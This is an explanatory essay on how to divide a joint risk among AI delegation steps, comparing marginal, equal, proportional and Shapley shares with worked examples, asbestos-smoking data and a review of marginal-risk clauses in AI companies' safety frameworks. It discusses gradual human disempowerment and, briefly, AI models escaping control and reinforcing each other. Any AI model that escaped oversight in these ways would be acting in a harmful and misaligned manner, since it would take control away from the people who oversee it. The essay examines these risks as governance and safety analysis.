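# Dividing a joint risk among AI delegation steps: marginal, average and Shapley shares

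## Why the risks of separate AI delegation steps do not add up

AI delegation is the transfer of tasks, decisions or powers from people to artificial intelligence systems. It tends to happen in steps. A retailer might let an AI system set its prices, later let a second system audit those prices, and then close the office that used to set them by hand. Each step may bring some risk that people permanently lose control of the activity. How much risk a step brings depends on which other steps the retailer has taken, so the risks of the steps, assessed one at a time, need not sum to the risk of the whole arrangement.

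Because the risks of separate steps do not add up, it is hard to say how much of the total belongs to a particular step. A regulator may need to know this to hold somebody responsible, an insurer to set a premium, and a board to decide whether to go ahead. Each of them needs a rule for dividing a joint risk, meaning a risk that several steps produce together. Several rules exist, and they give different results, mostly because they differ in how they treat the part of the risk that no step produces alone.

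### Delegation and gradual disempowerment

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) treats delegation as a sequence of decisions that allocate tasks and also transfer authority, responsibility and accountability. The features it uses to distinguish delegations include how closely the delegator monitors the work and how far its effects can be undone. A "delegation step" here is a single decision to hand a task, a check or a power to an AI system, or to give up a means of taking it back. The second kind of step transfers no work to the AI system, but it changes what the other steps can lead to.

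In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) define delegation more narrowly, as adopting an AI system's advice in a consequential decision with little checking, comparison or thought. They add that most studies so far record what people intend or report, so the extent of delegation in this sense is still unclear.

Many steps that look reasonable one by one could together leave people without control of the institutions they depend on. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named this possibility in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and their account starts with competition. A firm that keeps strict human oversight while its rivals let AI systems decide faster and more cheaply will tend to fall behind, so even managers who would rather keep people in charge are under pressure to delegate. Governments face the same pressure from other governments. Economies and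 states have also served human interests partly because they needed human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI systems take over that work, economies and states need people less, and people lose influence they never had to exercise deliberately. This can happen without any AI system seizing power. Kulveit and colleagues hold that this loss of influence can continue even while every system meets the goals its operators set for it.

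They argue that losses in one domain worsen losses in another, which matters for dividing risk. Suppose that AI systems displace most paid work and the state responds by redistributing the profits. Citizens then depend on the state for their income, while the state no longer depends on their taxes. The redistribution makes up for their lost income but further weakens their political influence. An analyst who assessed the risks of automating work and automating government separately, and then added them, would miss this interaction.

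This argument describes mechanisms without measuring them, and it has critics. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that reinforces the danger. Real societies interpret what is happening to them, quarrel over it and organise against it, and Jedlička expects this opposition to slow or redirect the process. If that is right, some delegation steps provoke resistance that makes later ones less dangerous. The dispute is then over whether steps raise or lower each other's risk, and neither account gives any reason to expect the risks simply to add up.

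Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that even extensive delegation does not permanently disempower people as long as they keep effective decision rights, options for replacing the systems and institutions able to revise the arrangement. The loss becomes permanent only when no realistic way of restoring control remains. They also do not calculate catastrophic risk by simply multiplying its factors, because a single factor of zero would make the total risk zero, and a one-time action by a system that soon stops running can still do lasting harm. One of their illustrative formulas has a term for each factor and another for each pair of factors. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, makes a similar point using Charles Perrow's older theory of "normal accidents". According to Perrow, minor failures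 in a complex and tightly coupled system can interact and cause a catastrophe even though each component appears to work as intended.

### Three steps and eight risks

A small example makes the arithmetic visible. Its numbers are invented, and they describe no real organisation. An organisation considers three delegation steps:

- **A** hands its operating decisions to an AI system.
- **B** hands the checking of those decisions to an AI system.
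- **C** lets go the reserve staff who could take the work back.

The harm in question is a lasting loss of control over the operation. The joint risk function v(S) is the risk that results if the organisation takes exactly the steps in the set S. It measures risk relative to a baseline in which the organisation takes no steps, so the risk of taking none is zero by definition. Three steps allow eight combinations, including taking none.

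| Steps taken | Added risk of lasting loss of control, v(S), in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A | 2 |
| B | 1 |
| C | 0 |
| A and B | 9 |
| A and C | 5 |
| B and C | 1 |
| A, B and C | 18 |

Letting the reserve staff go does no harm while people still run the operation, so C adds no risk, either alone or on top of B. Once an AI system makes the operating decisions, however, the reserve staff are needed to return the operation to human control, and losing them raises the risk from 2 to 5. Handing over both the decisions and the checks is even more dangerous, since one system may miss the other's error and no person is looking. With all three steps, an error can go unnoticed, and if somebody does notice it, nobody is left who can run the operation by hand.

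A step's marginal contribution is the change in risk when the organisation adds that step to a given set of others. For step i and a set S that does not contain it, this is v(S with i) − v(S). The contribution depends on which other steps the organisation has taken. Step A adds 2 points if the organisation has taken no other steps, 5 if it has taken only C, 8 if it has taken only B, and 17 if it has taken both.

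A step's first-in contribution is its marginal contribution when no other step is taken, and its last-in contribution is its marginal contribution when all other steps are taken.

| Step | First-in contribution | Last-in contribution |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 18 − 1 = 17 |
| B | 1 | 18 − 5 = 13 |
| C | 0 | 18 − 9 = 9 |
| Sum | 3 | 39 |

The total risk is 18, but neither column sums to 18. Suppose three managers each commission a risk assessment of their own step, and each assessor assumes the rest of the organisation stays as it is. The assessors will report 2, 1 and 0, and a board that adds these up will believe it is accepting 3 points of risk when it is accepting 18. Now suppose all three steps are in place, and an auditor works out how far the risk would fall if the organisation reversed each step alone. Each of the auditor's answers will be correct, but they will sum to more than twice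 the total risk.

The gap comes from interaction, the part of a joint risk that no step produces alone. A alone produces 2 points of risk, B alone produces 1 and C alone produces none. A and B together produce 9, so 6 points come from their interaction. A and C together produce 5, so 3 points come from theirs. B and C together produce 1, the same as B alone, so their interaction is zero. All three steps together produce 18. Subtracting the single-step risks (2 and 1) and the pair interactions (6 and 3) leaves 6 points that arise only when all three steps are present. This three-way interaction also equals the risk of the full set, minus the risks of the three pairs, plus the risks of the three single steps: 18 − 9 − 5 − 1 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 6.

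| Source of the risk | Points |
|---|---|
| A alone | 2 |
| B alone | 1 |
| A with B | 6 |
| A with C | 3 |
| A with B and C | 6 |
| Total | 18 |

This breakdown explains both wrong sums. First-in contributions leave out every interaction, so they sum to only the 3 points that single steps produce. Last-in contributions include each interaction once for every step involved, because removing any one of those steps would remove the interaction. Their sum therefore includes the 6 points from A with B twice, the 3 points from A with C twice, and the 6 points from all three steps together three times, giving 2 + 1 + 12 + 6 + 18 = 39.

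So 15 of the 18 points do not come from any single step. A rule has the property of full division if its shares sum exactly to the total, and any such rule must divide those 15 points among the steps. The best-known candidate, the Shapley share, averages a step's marginal contribution over every order in which the organisation could add the steps. The table of interactions gives no reason to prefer that rule or any other. It shows that 6 points arise only when both A and B are present, but not whether A's manager should answer for three of them, all of them or none.

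### Steps that duplicate each other

Interaction can also be negative. A different organisation might give an AI system control over its payments through two separate grants of authority, P and Q, either of which is enough to make the harm possible. The risk is 10 points with P alone, with Q alone, or with both. The first-in contributions sum to 20, twice the total. The last-in contributions are both zero, because revoking one grant leaves the risk unchanged while the other stands. The interaction is 10 − 10 − 10 = −10.

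The people who approved P and Q can each truthfully say that the risk would have been the same without their own step. If a step's share of the risk were the difference it made to the outcome, nobody would be assigned any of the organisation's 10 points of risk.

A weaker form of this overlap appears even between independent steps. If two such steps each carry a 10 percent chance of the same harm, the chance that at least one of them causes it is 19 percent rather than 20, because both would cause it in one case out of a hundred. For small risks the correction is negligible, with 2 percent and 1 percent combining to 2.98 percent. Steps A and B, which carry those same risks separately, reach 9 percent together, so in that example they must affect each other.

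When safeguards are redundant, the joint risk of removing them can exceed the sum of the single-step risks. Suppose that a human checker and a reserve team could each prevent a certain harm unaided. Dismissing either one alone adds no risk, but dismissing both exposes the organisation to the full danger. Each first-in contribution is therefore zero, and each last-in contribution equals the whole risk. The steps that remove redundant protections interact positively, whereas steps that introduce redundant causes of harm interact negatively. A programme of delegation can easily contain both kinds of interaction, and they may partly cancel. The single-step risks could even sum to the total without the steps being independent.

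### Asbestos and smoking

Lung cancer research provides an example with real data. In *Asbestos Exposure, Cigarette Smoking and Death Rates*, Hammond, Selikoff and Seidman (1979) compared lung cancer deaths among US insulation workers, who were exposed to asbestos at work, with those among men who had no such exposure. Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU) reprints the study's age-standardised rates for its students.

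| Group | Lung-cancer deaths per 100,000 man-years |
|---|---|
| Neither asbestos nor smoking | 11 |
| Asbestos only | 58 |
| Smoking only | 123 |
| Asbestos and smoking | 602 |

Compared with men who had neither exposure, asbestos alone adds 47 deaths per 100,000 man-years and smoking alone adds 111, according to the published differences, which involve some rounding. These sum to 158, but both exposures together add 590. The remaining 432 deaths occur only when the two exposures are combined.

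Epidemiologists often ask what fraction of the deaths in a group would not have occurred without a given exposure. Among smokers who worked with asbestos, removing the asbestos would lower the death rate from 602 to 123, so about 80 percent of the deaths are attributable to asbestos. Removing the smoking would lower it from 602 to 58, so about 90 percent are attributable to smoking. Each fraction is a last-in contribution divided by the whole death rate. The two fractions correctly sum to 170 percent because most of the deaths needed both causes and so count under both.

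Bridbord, Decoufle and colleagues had drawn the general conclusion a year earlier, in *Estimates of the Fraction of Cancer in the United States* (1978). Other researchers had divided the nation's cancers among diet, tobacco, occupation and other causes, assigning each cancer to one cause. Bridbord and colleagues called this a fallacy and noted that correct percentages would sum to well over 100, citing asbestos and smoking as one example. The VCU page has a question for students about which of these two substances accounts for most lung cancer. For the men in the bottom row of the table, it can be answered only after choosing a rule for dividing the shared deaths.

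Klebe, Leigh and colleagues (2019), in *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer*, break the 1979 result into parts in the same way as the three-step example. If a smoking asbestos worker has 53 times the risk of a man with neither exposure, 1 of the 53 parts is the background risk, 10 come from smoking, 4 from asbestos and 38 from the interaction. They insist that nobody can divide the 38 between the two causes, because the fibres and the smoke act together in the same cells. This biological argument is persuasive, but a court or a compensation fund can still divide the 38 by convention, as long as it does not treat the resulting shares as a biological finding.

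The size of the interaction also depends on whether risks are compared as ratios or as differences. Asbestos alone multiplied the death rate by about 5 and smoking alone by about 11, and the product, 55, is close to the 53 observed for both together. The causes therefore barely interact on a ratio scale, since each multiplies the risk by roughly the same factor whether or not the other is present, but the interaction is very large when measured in deaths. A joint risk in percentage points is like a count of deaths, so differences are the relevant measure for delegation steps.

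Later studies mostly confirm an interaction, but their estimates of its size differ. *Asbestos, asbestosis, smoking, and lung cancer* (Markowitz, Levin and colleagues, 2013) followed 2,377 North American insulators and separated those with asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, from those without it. *Additive Synergism between Asbestos and Smoking in Lung Cancer Risk* (Ngamwong, Tangamornsuksan and colleagues, 2015) pooled 17 studies, ten of which compared patients with controls. The table gives the risk in each group as a multiple of the risk with neither exposure. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

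| Study | Asbestos only | Smoking only | Both | Part of the joint risk due to interaction | Sum of the two attributable fractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond and colleagues | 5.2 | 10.9 | 53.2 | 72% | 170% |
| Markowitz and colleagues, with asbestosis | 7.4 | 10.3 | 36.8 | 55% | 152% |
| Ngamwong and colleagues, patient-control studies | 1.7 | 5.65 | 8.7 | 27% | 116% |
| Markowitz and colleagues, without asbestosis | 3.6 | 10.3 | 14.4 | 10% | 103% |

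For insulators without asbestosis, the combined risk was close to the sum of the two separate risks, and the small excess is well within the statistical uncertainty. The pooled figures are low partly because Ngamwong and colleagues had to combine studies that used different cutoffs for exposure, and because several of the studies counted light smokers as non-smokers, which narrows the differences between groups.

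Other reviews report similarly mixed results. *Exposure–Response Analyses of Asbestos and Lung Cancer Subtypes* (2017) reports a more than additive effect in men for every type of lung cancer examined. *Absence of multiplicative interactions between occupational lung carcinogens and tobacco smoking* (2017) lists a British cohort in which the joint risk exceeded the sum of the separate risks and a cohort of Quebec miners in which it did not. Klebe and colleagues respond to the Quebec result by citing Lee's re-analysis, which found more than additive effects in 30 of 31 datasets.

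After decades of studying two causes and thousands of deaths, researchers can say with some confidence that the joint risk usually exceeds the sum of the separate risks. But they disagree about whether the interaction makes up a tenth of the joint risk or nearly three quarters. Any division of that risk is therefore uncertain too, and there is little reason to expect that v(S) will be easier to estimate for AI systems.

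### Blame, incentives and choice

People ask for a step's share of a risk for at least three purposes, and a figure that serves one purpose may mislead when used for another.

Whoever assigns blame must decide who answers for how much of a harm, after the steps are in place and perhaps after the harm has occurred. Shares that sum to the total are attractive for this purpose because a victim should receive compensation equal to the loss, not 1.7 times the loss. Asbestos litigation shows how much the division of blame depends on the rule for assigning it. Klebe and colleagues describe a common practice of treating a doubled risk as a 50 percent probability that the exposure caused a given worker's disease, which lawyers can then compare with the civil standard of proof. The epidemiologist Greenland objects that relative risk alone cannot yield that probability. Some civil courts have asked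 for much less than a doubling, and have accepted a 10 percent increase in risk as a sign that the exposure contributed materially to the disease.

Incentives are meant to influence decisions that other people have yet to make. Suppose a different department controls each step in the three-step organisation. If the staffing department expects a charge equal to the first-in contribution of C, which is zero, it has no reason to keep the reserve staff on, even when the other departments have gone ahead with A and B. A charge equal to the last-in contribution would give it a reason. But if every department were charged on that basis, the charges would total 39 points when the risk is 18. Charges used as incentives should be judged by how they change behaviour, and a division that seems fair after the event may be a poor incentive.

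An organisation deciding whether to take a step should look at the risk that step would add. If it has already taken A and B and cannot reverse them, letting the reserve staff go (step C) raises the risk from 9 to 18 points. The board should weigh those 9 extra points against the salaries it would save. An equal share, the total risk divided by the number of steps, would put C at 6 points and make the dismissal look safer than it is. After an accident, equal shares might still be a defensible way for three departments to split the bill.

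## Marginal contributions, or the difference one step makes

The marginal view of risk applies the reasoning about the reserve staff to every decision. On this view, whoever decides on a step should compare how the world would be with the step and without it, and treat the difference as the step's risk.

A risk that exists whichever option is chosen is no reason to prefer one of them, and assigning part of it to one option distorts the comparison. An equal share made dismissing the staff look too safe, and it can also make a harmless step look dangerous. In the example of the organisation with two overlapping grants of authority over its payments, suppose P is already in force and produces its 10 points of risk. Adding Q would not change the risk, but an equal division would assign 5 points to Q. A manager who rejected Q for that reason would lose whatever benefit it offered without making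 the organisation any safer.

Differences are also easier to measure than totals. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London research non-profit, notes that catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context. This makes their absolute probability hard to estimate, but comparing two situations can still be informative.

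Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, build a method on this for organisations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system. They define marginal risk as the risk of the new system minus the risk of the baseline. Their example is an office where two people score every application, and a third steps in if the two scores differ by more than a set amount. Managers want to replace one reviewer with an AI system. Nobody knows which past decisions were right, so the office can't calculate an error rate for either arrangement. Chen and colleagues accept the human pair as tolerable and compare the alternatives on things a computer can measure, such as whether a reviewer's scores stay the same when an application is reworded. The method doesn't need an error rate, but it relies on the human pair being as safe as assumed.

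### Counting the steps that a step brings with it

Comparing "A alone" with "nothing" is a poor way to assess A if A makes other steps likelier. Once an AI system takes the operating decisions, human checkers may be too slow to keep up with it, and reserve staff who never work begin to look like an avoidable expense. The competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe also makes further steps likelier. The marginal comparison should therefore include all the consequences of taking the step or not taking it.

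Suppose that A brings both B and C with probability 0.6 and neither of them otherwise, and that without A the organisation would take no step at all. The expected effect of A is then

0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 18 = 0.8 + 10.8 = 11.6 points.

If p is the probability that A leads to the other two steps, the difference A makes is 2 + 16p points. It ranges from 2, A's first-in contribution, when A never leads to the other steps, to 18 when it always does. The upper end exceeds A's last-in contribution of 17 because the last-in comparison removes A but keeps B and C, and B alone carries 1 point of risk. Here B would never have happened without A, so that point is also part of the difference A makes.

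A board that would accept up to 10 points of risk for the benefits of A should go ahead if p is below 0.5 and refuse if it is higher. The decision depends on a forecast of the board's own later conduct, because a resolution to stop after A can fail and boards change. If the organisation can bind itself, for instance through a contract that requires human checks and a standing reserve, A adds only 2 points, and the commitment removes 9.6 points of expected risk. If it cannot, an assessment that puts A at 2 points understates the expected risk by 9.6 points.

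Such figures are useful for guiding choices, not for dividing a total. Suppose A goes ahead and the board later decides on B and C together. The correct figure for that decision is 18 − 2 = 16. Adding it to the 11.6 for A gives 27.6 points, although the total risk is 18, because the board has counted the later steps twice, first as a likely consequence of A and again when it takes them. A defender of the marginal view can accept this, since each figure compares two options at one moment and nobody has a reason to add them up. The problem arises when people use a marginal figure to show that they are responsible for only a little of a danger. Whether a charge of that size would make anyone more careful is a separate question.

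### Marginal risk in AI safety frameworks

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out which capabilities they would regard as dangerous and how they would respond to them. Thirteen organisations had published one by October 2025. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) compared the company's own models with those of its competitors, openly or by implication. Such comparisons are unusual in other industries. According to the brief, it is hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because another airline has killed more passengers.

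The reason for the comparison is that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if a rival has released an equally capable model with weaker protections, because somebody who wants help with a weapon can use that one instead. Safeguards also cost money and take time, though no company gives this as its reason.

The marginal risk section of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), as reprinted by Williams and colleagues, allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer and share information that supports its claim to be more protective. In August 2026,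 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, because it no longer suited the systems the company was building (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* of 1 September still used the framework to classify a new model.

Anthropic has replaced the clause that GovAI examined. That clause, in the May 2025 policy, allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent measures, on the ground that Anthropic's own addition to the risk would be small. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to do alone. This version took effect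 on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as the newest in December 2026.

The new policy still allows marginal reasoning, but with conditions. Anthropic commits to acknowledging when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the industry's total risk. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and defends a decision partly by its small marginal contribution, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors, and what it has done to promote regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the decision, as well as the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the resulting risk reports as covering both overall and marginal risk, so that the company can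 signal that it finds the industry's risk too high.

Some of Anthropic's commitments make its own rules stricter depending on how it compares with competitors. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development or release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If every competitor at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their safety. These commitments apply only when the evidence about competitors is strong, and Anthropic expects to lack such evidence often.

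For the remaining four companies, the wording below is from the versions that Williams and colleagues examined in October 2025.

| Company | Version | How the comparison enters |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Security levels may change if public models with similar capabilities have weaker security |
| Meta | February 2025 | A model is critical only if a specified threat scenario would not occur without it |
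| Microsoft | February 2025 | Assessors consider what a model adds to available tools, including models anyone can download |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Assessors ask what a model adds to public research and existing tools, such as internet search |

Meta's test describes a last-in contribution in words. Applied strictly, it gives the same result as in the case of the two grants of authority over payments. If either of two models would be enough to carry out an attack, neither is necessary for it, so neither counts as critical. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

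Comparing a model with a competitor's also loses much of the practical advantage that marginal risk is supposed to have. A company must work out what its rival's model can do, how well the rival protects it, and how weakening its own safeguards would change the total risk. Companies struggle to judge even their own models' capabilities. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections in May 2025 while it was still determining whether the model needed them. A rival's safeguards are even harder to assess, because some are confidential and others act before release and leave no trace. The likely errors also favour the company making the comparison. If it overestimates the rival's capabilities or underestimates the rival's safeguards, it will conclude that it may relax its own safeguards.

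### Harm that would happen anyway

A harm is overdetermined when several causes are present and fewer would have been enough, as with the two grants of authority over payments.

In an online debate in 2026, a critic of marginal reasoning in AI policy argued that it could not excuse very much. The critic reasoned that there are between three and ten leading developers, depending on how one counts, so each one's marginal risk should be between a third and a tenth of the total. If the total is an intolerable risk of human extinction, the critic argued, a tenth of it is intolerable too. Another participant answered with a hypothetical example in which each developer has an 80 percent chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone, and a 10 percent chance of having made it safe by then. The first developer to build such a system determines the outcome, because a safe system would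 prevent dangerous ones from arising later. The risk of catastrophe is then 90 percent of the chance that at least one developer builds such a system.

| Developers | Chance that at least one succeeds | Risk of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer adds 2.88 points, far less than a third of the 89.28 points of risk the three create together. The developers are interchangeable, so each adds the same amount when added last. These last-in contributions sum to 8.64 points, less than a tenth of the joint risk.

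The critic conceded that the original estimate was too simple and said that it works better when the risks are small, which is true. If each developer had only a 1 percent chance of success, the total risk with three developers would be about 2.67 percent, and the third would add 0.88 percentage points, almost exactly a third of the total.

The critic had been more concerned that the estimate ignores the correlation between the developers' risks. The developers use similar technology, and if it is dangerous at one company, it is probably dangerous at the others. This correlation makes each additional developer matter less. In the extreme case, where the three succeed or fail together, the risk would be 72 percent with one developer or with three, so the third would add nothing. Competition has the opposite effect, since another rival may push everyone to take more chances.

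A small marginal figure is still correct for the decision it describes. If two developers will go ahead regardless, the third can lower the risk by only 2.88 points by withdrawing, and no rule for sharing out the total can change that. Another reply in the same debate was that developers defend their work because they think their participation improves the odds, not because it adds little risk. Anthropic's policy contains a version of this argument, that a careful developer that paused alone would let less careful ones set the pace and would lose its chance to do useful safety research. Comparing the world with and without the developer then includes benefits as well as risks, and the dispute is over whether those benefits are real.

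But the figure depends on treating the other developers' conduct as fixed. Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as one that takes into account the risks "unavoidably posed" by other AI systems. Those risks may be unavoidable for Anthropic, but each rival can avoid its own contribution, and could in turn see the risks from Anthropic's systems as unavoidable. A government able to stop all three developers in the example would be deciding about 89.28 points of risk. The marginal method can measure the effect of that decision too, provided that someone is able to make it. No developer can make it alone, and none will find the larger figure by assessing its own project.

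Williams and colleagues use an asbestos case to show how the law may respond. A worker spends a career at five mines that provide no protection, and exposure at any two of them is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos. Each company can say that the worker would have fallen ill without its negligence. The first-in contribution is also zero, since one mine alone is harmless. A mine makes a difference only when the worker has been exposed at exactly one other, and neither of the two usual comparisons covers that case. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every company liable. They would drop the requirement that the harm would not have occurred but for the defendant's conduct, because applying it would leave a sick worker with nobody to sue.

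Climate attribution raises the same difficulty. To estimate how much heat damage is due to one fossil-fuel producer, a researcher can model the climate with everyone's emissions and then remove that producer's, or start without industrial emissions and add that producer's. The results differ whenever damage is not proportional to emissions. Suppose ten equal producers cause all the warming, warming is proportional to emissions, and damage grows with the square of warming and totals 100 units. Removing one producer reduces the damage from 100 units to 81, a difference of 19. Adding the same producer to a world without warming causes 1 unit of damage. Across all ten producers, the shares add up to 190 units under the first method and 10 under the second.

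With damage of this kind, measuring an emitter's contribution by leaving it out makes the contribution look large, whereas with overdetermined harm it looks small. This difference matters for AI delegation. In the three-step example, the steps worsen each other, so no manager could use marginal reasoning to excuse their own step. The competitor clauses in safety frameworks make sense only where dangerous models duplicate each other's effects, so that a second model adds little harm.

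How often one model's risk duplicates another's depends on the type of harm. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues say duplication requires that attackers know about the rival's less protected model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. Accidents are more likely to increase with the number of people exposed, so a second chatbot that gives bad medical advice harms additional patients. The brief considers duplication least plausible for loss of control. If one model has a 1 percent chance of escaping control, adding a second could roughly double the risk, and escaped models might exchange code or reinforce each other's behaviour. In that case, a competitor's carelessness would be a reason for more caution.

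### Baselines that move

The choice of baseline can change a marginal figure greatly. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists several baselines that AI developers could use: human performance on the same task, the technology available at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* divides baselines into two kinds. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper's review of safety policies found that developers do not consistently specify which kind they mean.

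Both kinds can appear in one document. To decide whether a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, Anthropic compares a world that has the model with one that has only the best AI models of 2023. Its marginal risk analysis instead compares Anthropic's systems with those of current competitors. A model could add a great deal by the first comparison and almost nothing by the second.

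A post-AI baseline is dangerous because it rises with every release, so each new model may seem to add little risk while the total becomes unacceptable. This could happen in the three-step example if the organisation took one step a year and its board approved any step that added no more than 10 points.

| Year | Step | Added since last year | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2 | 2 |
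| 2 | B | 7 | 9 |
| 3 | C | 9 | 18 |

Every step passes when measured from the previous year, but C fails when measured from the start. The organisation ends up with nearly twice the risk its limit seemed to allow, although no one has miscalculated or concealed anything.

Replacing an existing process can lead to the same result less visibly. Once the office studied by Chen and colleagues has replaced one of its two reviewers with an AI, the mixed pair becomes the accepted arrangement, and managers may use it as the baseline when they propose replacing the second reviewer. The mixed pair compared well with two people, but nobody has established how risky it is. If that comparison missed something, the baseline for the next one will contain the same error.

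A competitor's model is an especially unstable baseline, since the least careful company can lower it for everyone. Williams and colleagues describe this happening suddenly, when one company abandons a safeguard and the others follow to avoid a disadvantage, or gradually, when many small relaxations accumulate unnoticed. A moving baseline need not lower the standard. European transport regulation uses a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the best existing ones. This permits no increase in risk, so any change in the standard is an improvement.

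The case for the moving baseline is that the earlier steps have already happened when a board makes its decision. A fixed baseline also gives poor guidance once the organisation has crossed its limit. At 18 points, every later proposal fails against it, even one that adds no risk or one that reduces the risk from 18 to 12. A board should ask for both figures, because it needs the moving baseline to choose between its options and the fixed one to see how much risk has built up. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state which baseline they are using and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

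### Cutting a large step into small ones

Even with an agreed baseline, a limit on each step gives people a reason to take smaller steps. Suppose the organisation has taken A and C, so that its risk is 5 points, and now forbids any step that adds more than 3. Handing the checks to an AI system would add 13 points and break the rule. But the department could hand over a fifth of the checks at a time. If the risk grows evenly, each stage adds 2.6 points and is allowed, and after five stages the organisation's risk is 18 points. The department may not intend to evade the rule, because introducing a new system in stages is ordinary good practice. Williams and colleagues report that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, has warned that companies' use of marginal risk could lead to "risk creep".

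The marginal view can account for part of this. If the first stage makes the others more likely, its true effect includes them, just as the effect of A included B and C. Suppose the first fifth leads to the remaining four with probability 0.8 and otherwise to nothing further. Its expected effect is then 2.6 + 0.8 × 10.4 = 10.92 points, well over the limit. An assessor who considers what a pilot project is likely to lead to will therefore not be misled by its small size.

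That answer fails when the stages belong to different people. If ten companies each add 1 point a month to a shared risk, the total rises by 10 points. The companies may act independently of each other, in which case even a comparison that looks far ahead shows only 1 point for each. A limit on the running total would constrain their combined effect, but a limit applied to each company's addition alone would not.

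## Average shares, or dividing the total equally or in proportion

The simplest way to divide a joint risk is to average it over the steps. If three steps together carry 18 points of risk, each gets a share of 6 points.

The word "average" is ambiguous here. An equal share averages over steps, so every step gets the same figure. The Shapley share is also an average, but it is taken over the possible orders of the steps and usually differs from step to step.

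### Four rules applied to the same three steps

Equal division uses only the total and the number of steps. Other simple rules start with a benchmark figure for each step, then adjust the figures to sum to the total. The first-in contributions of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, which sum to 3, 15 points below the total of 18. Their last-in contributions are 17, 13 and 9, which sum to 39, 21 points above it. A rule can close the gap by multiplying every figure by the same factor or by adding the same amount to each. Adding the same amount to each first-in contribution gives the "equal surplus" rule.

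| Rule | Calculation for A | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 18 ÷ 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| In proportion to first-in risk | 18 × 2/3 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| In proportion to last-in risk | 18 × 17/39 | 7.8 | 6 | 4.2 |
| Equal surplus: first-in risk plus an equal split of the rest | 2 + 15/3 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

B gets 6 under every rule because its first-in and last-in contributions both happen to equal the average of the three. The rules disagree about A and C. The manager who let the reserve staff go is assigned a third of the risk or none of it, depending on the rule.

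Funaki, Koriyama and Nakada (2025), in *A Characterization of Egalitarian and Proportional Sharing Principles*, studied ways to correct benchmarks so that they sum to the total. If contributors with the same benchmark must receive the same share, among other conditions, the gap can only be divided equally or in proportion to the benchmarks. This result doesn't determine which benchmark to use. The equal division can be applied to last-in contributions, for instance, where subtracting 7 points from each gives 10, 6 and 2. Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues (2026), in *ESENSC*, study the average of these shares and the equal-surplus shares, which here are 8.5, 6 and 3.5. With three steps, this average always equals the Shapley share.

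The choice of rule also matters with real data. In the 1979 study of insulation workers, asbestos alone added 47 deaths, smoking alone 111 and both together 590. Asbestos's share of those 590 deaths would be 295 under equal division, 263 under equal surplus and about 176 in proportion to first-in risk.

Proportional shares are also unstable when the benchmark is small. If the assessors had put B's stand-alone risk at 2 points instead of 1, with the total unchanged, A's share in proportion to first-in risk would fall from 12 to 9, while its equal-surplus share would fall only from 7 to about 6.7. The problem gets much worse if some steps reduce risk. Hiraki and colleagues give a case in which one contributor adds 10 alone, another subtracts 9, and the two together produce 15. The benchmark sums to 1, so the proportional rule multiplies each contributor's stand-alone figure by 15 and assigns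 150 to the first and −135 to the second. If every benchmark figure is zero, as when an organisation dismisses two safeguards that could each have prevented the harm, first-in proportions are undefined, but equal surplus still assigns half to each.

### When nobody can tell the contributors apart

The main attraction of these rules is that they require few estimates. Hiraki and colleagues find that an equal share needs only two, the risk with all the steps and the risk with none. Equal surplus needs n + 2 for n steps, and the Shapley share in general needs all 2ⁿ. For ten steps, that means 2, 12 and 1,024 estimates. Anyone who accepts the total can check an equal share with a single division, whereas a more refined share may depend on estimates for combinations of steps that no organisation has tried.

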